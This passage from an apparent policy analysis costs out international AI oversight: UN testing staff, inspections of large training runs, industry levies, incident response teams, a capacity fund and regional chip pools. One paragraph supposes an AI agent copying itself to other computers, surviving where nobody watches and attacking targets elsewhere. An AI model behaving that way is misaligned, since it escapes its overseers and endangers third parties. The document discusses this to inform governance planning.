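Testing costs more because it requires people whom developers also want to hire. The average post in the UN office's request would cost about $196,000 a year, while frontier companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much. Britain's institute has attracted good people by offering them a public purpose and early access to models. The UN could offer the purpose but not yet the access.

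Even inspections would be affordable. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear verification, or a little over €500,000 per inspector, including laboratories, equipment and travel. At that rate, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's design for checking large training runs would cost about €125 million (around $145 million) a year, or 0.02% of the four companies' capital spending. This estimate excludes the research needed to make verification work, which could cost more than the inspectors.

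Governments could charge the industry for this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. A levy of 0.02% on the capital spending of the four companies would pay for the inspectors and make an international body less dependent on annual dues. But each government would have to collect the levy under its own law, and the United States could stop collecting it as easily as it can stop paying the UN. Contributors would also have to be denied any say in whom the inspectors visited.

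### What member states can do for themselves

International bodies depend on national officials to act on their findings. In November Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six, according to Global Issues. These teams receive warnings of cyberattacks, identify the affected computers and help their owners contain the damage.

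Fewer than 90 economies count as high-income, so most of the 500 teams must belong to companies, universities or individual agencies. High-income countries also have about twice as many people as low-income ones, so the gap of about 80 to one in teams falls to about 40 to one per person. There are about 25 low-income countries, so by this count at least 19 have no team.

A government can make little use of a warning it cannot check. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about a flaw in the Medicare portal, the agency's specialists needed four days to confirm it. A health ministry without such specialists might have been unable to confirm the flaw, and would have had to choose between taking a public service offline on a foreign company's word and leaving it exposed.

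One country's weakness can also harm the others. If an AI agent copies itself to other computers, it may survive longest where nobody is looking for it, and can then attack targets elsewhere. Developers and criminals who want to avoid supervision also have a reason to choose a country without a competent regulator. Large training runs are harder to carry out in some poor countries because they need more electricity than those countries can easily spare, but this obstacle will shrink as better algorithms reduce the power required.

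Weak regulators would also be a problem for a certification scheme. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a state without a competent regulator would fail its audit and could lose access to AI chips. If the auditors certified the state anyway, the certificate would no longer show that anyone was supervising its developers. Poorer states would need help, and time to use it, before the audits began.

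Models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member at the University of Pretoria cited by Berliner Zeitung. A laboratory in London or San Francisco is badly placed to test whether safeguards work in these languages. Marivate thinks more than 1,000 languages have enough of a foundation to catch up.

### The network, the fund and shared chips

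The UN supports 27 centres of excellence in five regions, which WAM describes as a network for cooperation on AI capacity-building. That is about one centre for every seven member states. The number is a poor measure of capability, because a centre could be a large institute or a few lecturers who train officials. It would be more useful to know how many can test a model or investigate an incident.

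Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that would seek initial commitments of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung points out that the Bridgetown declaration names no donors. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, $3 billion would give each government a one-time payment of about $22 million. This could set up a good response team or a small testing centre, but most governments would then have to fund the salaries themselves.

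Raising the money could take years. Governments agreed in November 2022 to create a fund for countries that suffer loss and damage from climate change. The fund invited its first funding requests three years later, when it had less than $800 million in pledges. On the same timetable, an AI fund agreed in 2027 would start choosing projects in 2030. It would also be asking for new money from rich governments, several of which are cutting foreign aid.

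Under the Bridgetown proposal for regional pools of AI chips, governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua. The European Union already does something similar with supercomputers, each hosted by a single country and used by researchers from many countries.

Sharing chips makes sense because a small country would leave its own idle much of the time. Suppose a chip costs $50,000, including its server and a share of the building. A pool of 1,000 would cost $50 million and draw about 1.4 MW, and one pool in each of five regions would cost $250 million, a twelfth of the proposed fund. Researchers could use the pools to adapt existing models to local languages and run safety tests. Training a frontier model would be impractical, since 1,000 chips would need about eight years to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run used as an example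 for verification.

The country hosting a regional computing pool could cut off its neighbours in a dispute, so members would want guaranteed shares of computing time in writing. They would probably also need American export licences for the best chips. Governments that wanted a register of AI chips could make registration a condition of joining a pool, which would give poorer countries access to computing power in return for accepting the rules.

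### Whether to start where frontier AI is built

There is a good case for putting effort first into the few countries that have frontier developers. The United States and China together hold nine-tenths of the computing power in known AI clusters, so competent regulators in those two countries could prevent many harms elsewhere. The Hugging Face breach began with weak network isolation and monitoring at OpenAI, which no response team in a low-income country could have fixed. Most of the delay in warning Australia also arose at OpenAI, before the company had noticed the intrusion.

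People who can test frontier models are also scarce. Ten for each of the UN's 193 member states would mean 1,930 people, many times the technical staff of Britain's institute. Spreading the available experts across that many countries could leave no institute able to do the work properly. Smaller countries could rely on British or European tests for most questions and do their own work on local languages and services.

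But prevention at the source depends on the governments there acting and warning everyone else, and no treaty requires the American government to do either for AI. Prevention also does little about a model whose weights are already public. And most governments came to the Global Dialogue asking for skills and computing power, so they may not support controls on frontier AI if they are told to wait for both.

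The two aims compete mainly for specialists and for diplomats' time. They compete less for money, because the United States, China and Britain can pay for their own regulators and would not draw on Guterres's fund. The sensible division is to concentrate expert testing where the developers are and give every country the means to respond to a warning.

The second part could start small. Staffing a contact point around the clock takes five or six people, since a week has 168 hours and staff take leave. At $50,000 per person a year, six-person contact points in all 25 or so low-income countries would cost about $7.5 million a year, or 0.25% of the fund's target. The contact points would need a larger team nearby to call for technical help. Some of the 27 centres could provide this if their host governments agreed to keep them staffed at night.
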